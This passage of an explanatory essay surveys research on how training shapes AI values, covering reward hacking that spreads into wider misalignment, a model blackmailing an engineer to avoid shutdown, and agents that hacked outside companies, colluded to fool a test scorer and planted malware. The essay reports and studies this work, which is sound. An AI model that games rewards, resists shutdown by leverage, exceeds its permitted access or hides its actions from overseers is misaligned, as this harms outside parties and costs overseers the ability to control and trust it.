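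Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which permission to cheat made no measurable difference to the models tested. The method has worked in two separate studies, but developers can't yet count on it to work for every model.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach Llama the permissive view before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to accept this view, speaking favourably of cheating when asked, defending the view in debates, and approving of examples of its own cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, although an interviewer would have expected it to treat cheating as harmless and otherwise behave well.

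The difference was clear even with only nine training runs. The four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, where higher is worse, while the five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in the group with the documents only about 0.8 percent of the time (1 in 126). Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were supposed to break.

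This result challenges Belrose more directly than emergent misalignment does, because the obvious value here was the one the model professed, and it poorly predicted the effects of further training. However, the same method worked when Jose and Stastny used it to create a new association. After they trained a model on documents linking cheating to particular ethical opinions, learning to cheat made it express those opinions. A model's values may be easier to predict when training adds a new association than when it has to override what the model already associates with an action.

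Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that a model could learn to cheat when only 1 percent of its fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and that later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training for sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

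These experiments support part of the argument from human kindness, because they show that a narrow reward can produce much broader values, though the values in this case were bad. Rewarding a few acts of cheating made a model generally untrustworthy. Rewarding a few kind acts might similarly make a model kind in general, but evidence about cheating can't establish this.

### Training a good character

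Developers try to give models good values. In character training, they write a set of principles or a description of a character, often called a constitution, and train the model to behave accordingly. They may use documents about the principles, examples of good answers, rewards for following the principles, or all of these.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that earlier training on documents can change what a model learns from fine-tuning examples. Models first trained on documents about different sets of principles could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

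Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, describe a simple case in which models made the same choices but gave different reasons. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to prefer six cheeses that are more common in America and to favour American companies. All the versions almost always made these choices. When the researchers asked for reasons, one version's answers referred to its constitution, while another's referred to what was good for America. Each version had learned its reason from its own constitution. If the constitution or American interests changed, the two versions might begin to choose differently.

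Trained traits carry over to some new situations. *Open Character Training* (2025) had an ordinary model write the first reply in a conversation, then asked a character-trained model to continue it. The trained models usually returned to their own character instead of keeping the ordinary style. They did so more often if their training had included texts in which the model reflected on itself, in addition to examples of good answers. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), models trained to avoid risky bets also avoided them when the choice involved different stakes or resources. Google's Gemma models acquired the trait much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen models, so the same training can succeed with one model and largely fail with another.

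A model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well in tasks where it uses software tools. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put models in fictional situations where they had access to a company's email and could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines the cause. Most of the alignment training for that generation of models had used RLHF on ordinary chats, with no tasks involving tools. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, this had been enough for models that people mainly talked to. But when the researchers ran a smaller version of the same training on a smaller model, its bad behaviour in tool-using tests fell only slightly.

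Anthropic concluded that Claude's blackmail came mostly from pretraining, and that later training had failed to remove it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that the company mainly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. If the company is right, Claude behaved badly partly by imitating fiction. It may also behave well by imitating the many decent people in its training text, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence on whether simple rewards can produce care.

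Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to have worked better than only showing it examples. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the study, reports that training on good answers reduced blackmail in one test from 22 to 15 percent, but adding ethical reasoning to the same answers reduced it to 3 percent. The researchers got similar gains from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma. This is encouraging because the model had to apply what it learned from advising other people to its own conduct. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the original blackmail test, but the models' developers now know that test well, so it no longer counts as an unfamiliar situation.

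### Whether the character lasts

A model may go through much more reinforcement learning after its character training. Khursheed and colleagues review several studies of what happens then. In one, a model trained not to scheme against its developers became only slightly worse during later training to improve its abilities. In another, some effects of training on documents about good behaviour disappeared during such training, and in a third, a small share of conflicting examples could erase them. Anthropic, reporting on AI agents that develop fixes for alignment failures, said it had not tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

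Khursheed and colleagues studied a harder case, in which later rewards directly oppose the character. They first trained a model to follow a constitution that required it to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests looked like maths problems. They measured how often it gave seriously harmful answers to similar requests it hadn't seen before.

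After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the rate had risen from 8 to 82 percent without character training and had reached 60 percent with it. By 120 steps, the two rates were almost the same. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65 percent at 120 steps. The early delay didn't come specifically from the rule against harm, because the rate rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution left out that rule.

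The character-trained models apparently still remembered their rules. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, they argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34 percent for the model without character training, which often just treated the request as a maths problem. People do something similar when they avoid feeling sympathy for a homeless man by deciding that he brought his troubles on himself. Remembering a rule may do little to restrain a model if rewards teach it to find exceptions.

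Parts of the character survived in behaviours other than the one being rewarded. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where cheating was rewarded. The character-trained models learned to cheat on these tasks too, but on short writing tasks with easily gamed scoring they cheated only about half as often as the model without character training. After the training on harmful requests, the character-trained models lied hardly any more than before, while the model without character training lied more.

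Including reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference to these results, although Kutasov and colleagues had found reasons helpful. The two findings may be compatible, because reasons might help a model apply its values to new situations without protecting those values from rewards that directly oppose them. Khursheed and colleagues used one small model and trained it only once on each constitution. Their rewards for dangerous answers were also artificial, since few developers would deliberately train a model to give such answers. But developers often reward cheating by accident, so the half of the study that rewarded cheating is closer to ordinary practice.

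### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

A few researchers have tried to copy something closer to human empathy, in which people's responses to their own pain and to other people's pain seem to overlap. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have more of this kind of overlap and tested whether they became less deceptive.

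They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they described. One said that the model wanted to steal an object and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The other said the same about a burglar called Bob. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the activity at one layer of the network, which is a list of *n* numbers, and measured how far apart the two lists were:

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*self*ᵢ − *other*ᵢ)²

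If the lists were just (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1), *D* would be (0.4² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.4. Gradient descent adjusted the weights to reduce *D*, so the network came to process the prompt about Bob more like the one about itself.

The main test uses a story in which the model and Bob both want to steal the same expensive object. Bob asks the model which room to look in, and an answer that sends him to the room with the cheap object counts as deceptive. Another version has the model compete with Bob in a treasure hunt. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

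| Model | Main test, before | After asking for honesty | After overlap training | Treasure hunt, before | Treasure hunt, after overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 100 | 0 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 99.6 | 0 |

These effects are large, and they carried over to the treasure hunt in two of the three models. The models could also still distinguish themselves from Bob. In a separate test where the model and Bob had each seen an object in a different place, Mistral and Gemma always identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95 percent of the time.

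It is less clear that the models became more caring. A thief asked which room they would suggest to themselves would naturally name the one with the valuable object. If training makes the network treat Bob's question the same way, it will name that room to Bob too, whether or not it wants him to have the object. A model that cared about the owner of the house would have good reason to lie to a burglar, so honesty in this story isn't the same as kindness. The training prompts were also very similar to the main test, and the smallest model hardly improved in the treasure hunt.

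Byrnes's account of human empathy suggests another limit. In that account, overlap alone doesn't determine whether someone welcomes or minds another person's feelings. Carauleanu and colleagues increased the overlap but added nothing that would make a model favor outcomes that are good for Bob.

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes a reward that would address this more directly. A model writes a reply to someone, predicts how that person would respond, and then swaps the names so that it is trained on the reward the other person would have received. Hewson didn't test the idea, and he admits that the method assumes other people want whatever the model wants. The method also considers only the person in the conversation, so the model might be kind to a user by helping them hurt somebody else.

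### Agents that harmed outsiders

The incidents of 2026 involved models working on long tasks with little supervision. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

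Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete in the permitted way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal the answers. They found no sign that the agents wanted to hurt the company. In a sense, this fits Belrose's prediction quite well, since someone who watched a model being rewarded for passing tests might well say that it valued passing tests. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, but if training did teach the agents to value passing tests, that obvious value was the wrong one for people to rely on.

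The agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in partly because they thought it would help other agents and partly because of what METR and Redwood Research call a general inclination to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did.

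This looks like the outcome Marks worried about, in which AIs learn to cooperate with each other but not with people. But the agents may not have been acting out of concern for each other. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and the agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of the same unreleased model and were pursuing much the same goal, so an agent could often advance its own goal by helping another.

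A few agents behaved differently. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to the same report, and Axios mentions another that kept using its stolen access but deleted nothing because of "huge ethical risks". So some moral considerations affected how agents acted, even under pressure from hundreds of others, but they rarely stopped an agent from joining. The investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and warn that it may have described the agents too charitably.

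Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four smaller incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each worked alone, and none tried to hide what it had done.

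After closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models that attacked real targets had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. It had at first thought they attacked because they believed everything was simulated. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library that programmers download from, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but fresh copies shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Clearer evidence didn't meaningfully change what the model did until there was no doubt left. This resembles the reasoning about the small weapon, except that nobody had set out to train it.

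Such behaviour is rare overall but can be common in certain conditions. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and they involved six of those runs, or about 0.004 percent. When the company later recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 case, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. An average over ordinary runs would have given almost no warning of this. The company's tests before release also gave too little warning, because they showed milder forms of both faults but not how far the model would go.

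Other cases suggest the problem isn't limited to one faulty exercise. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test where it was allowed to be online. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July, Anthropic had published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AIs.

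Later results show some improvement. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. In the recreated exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, and only after writing that the exercise was a simulation. This time they were right, so the result can't show what they would do to a company they had correctly identified as real.
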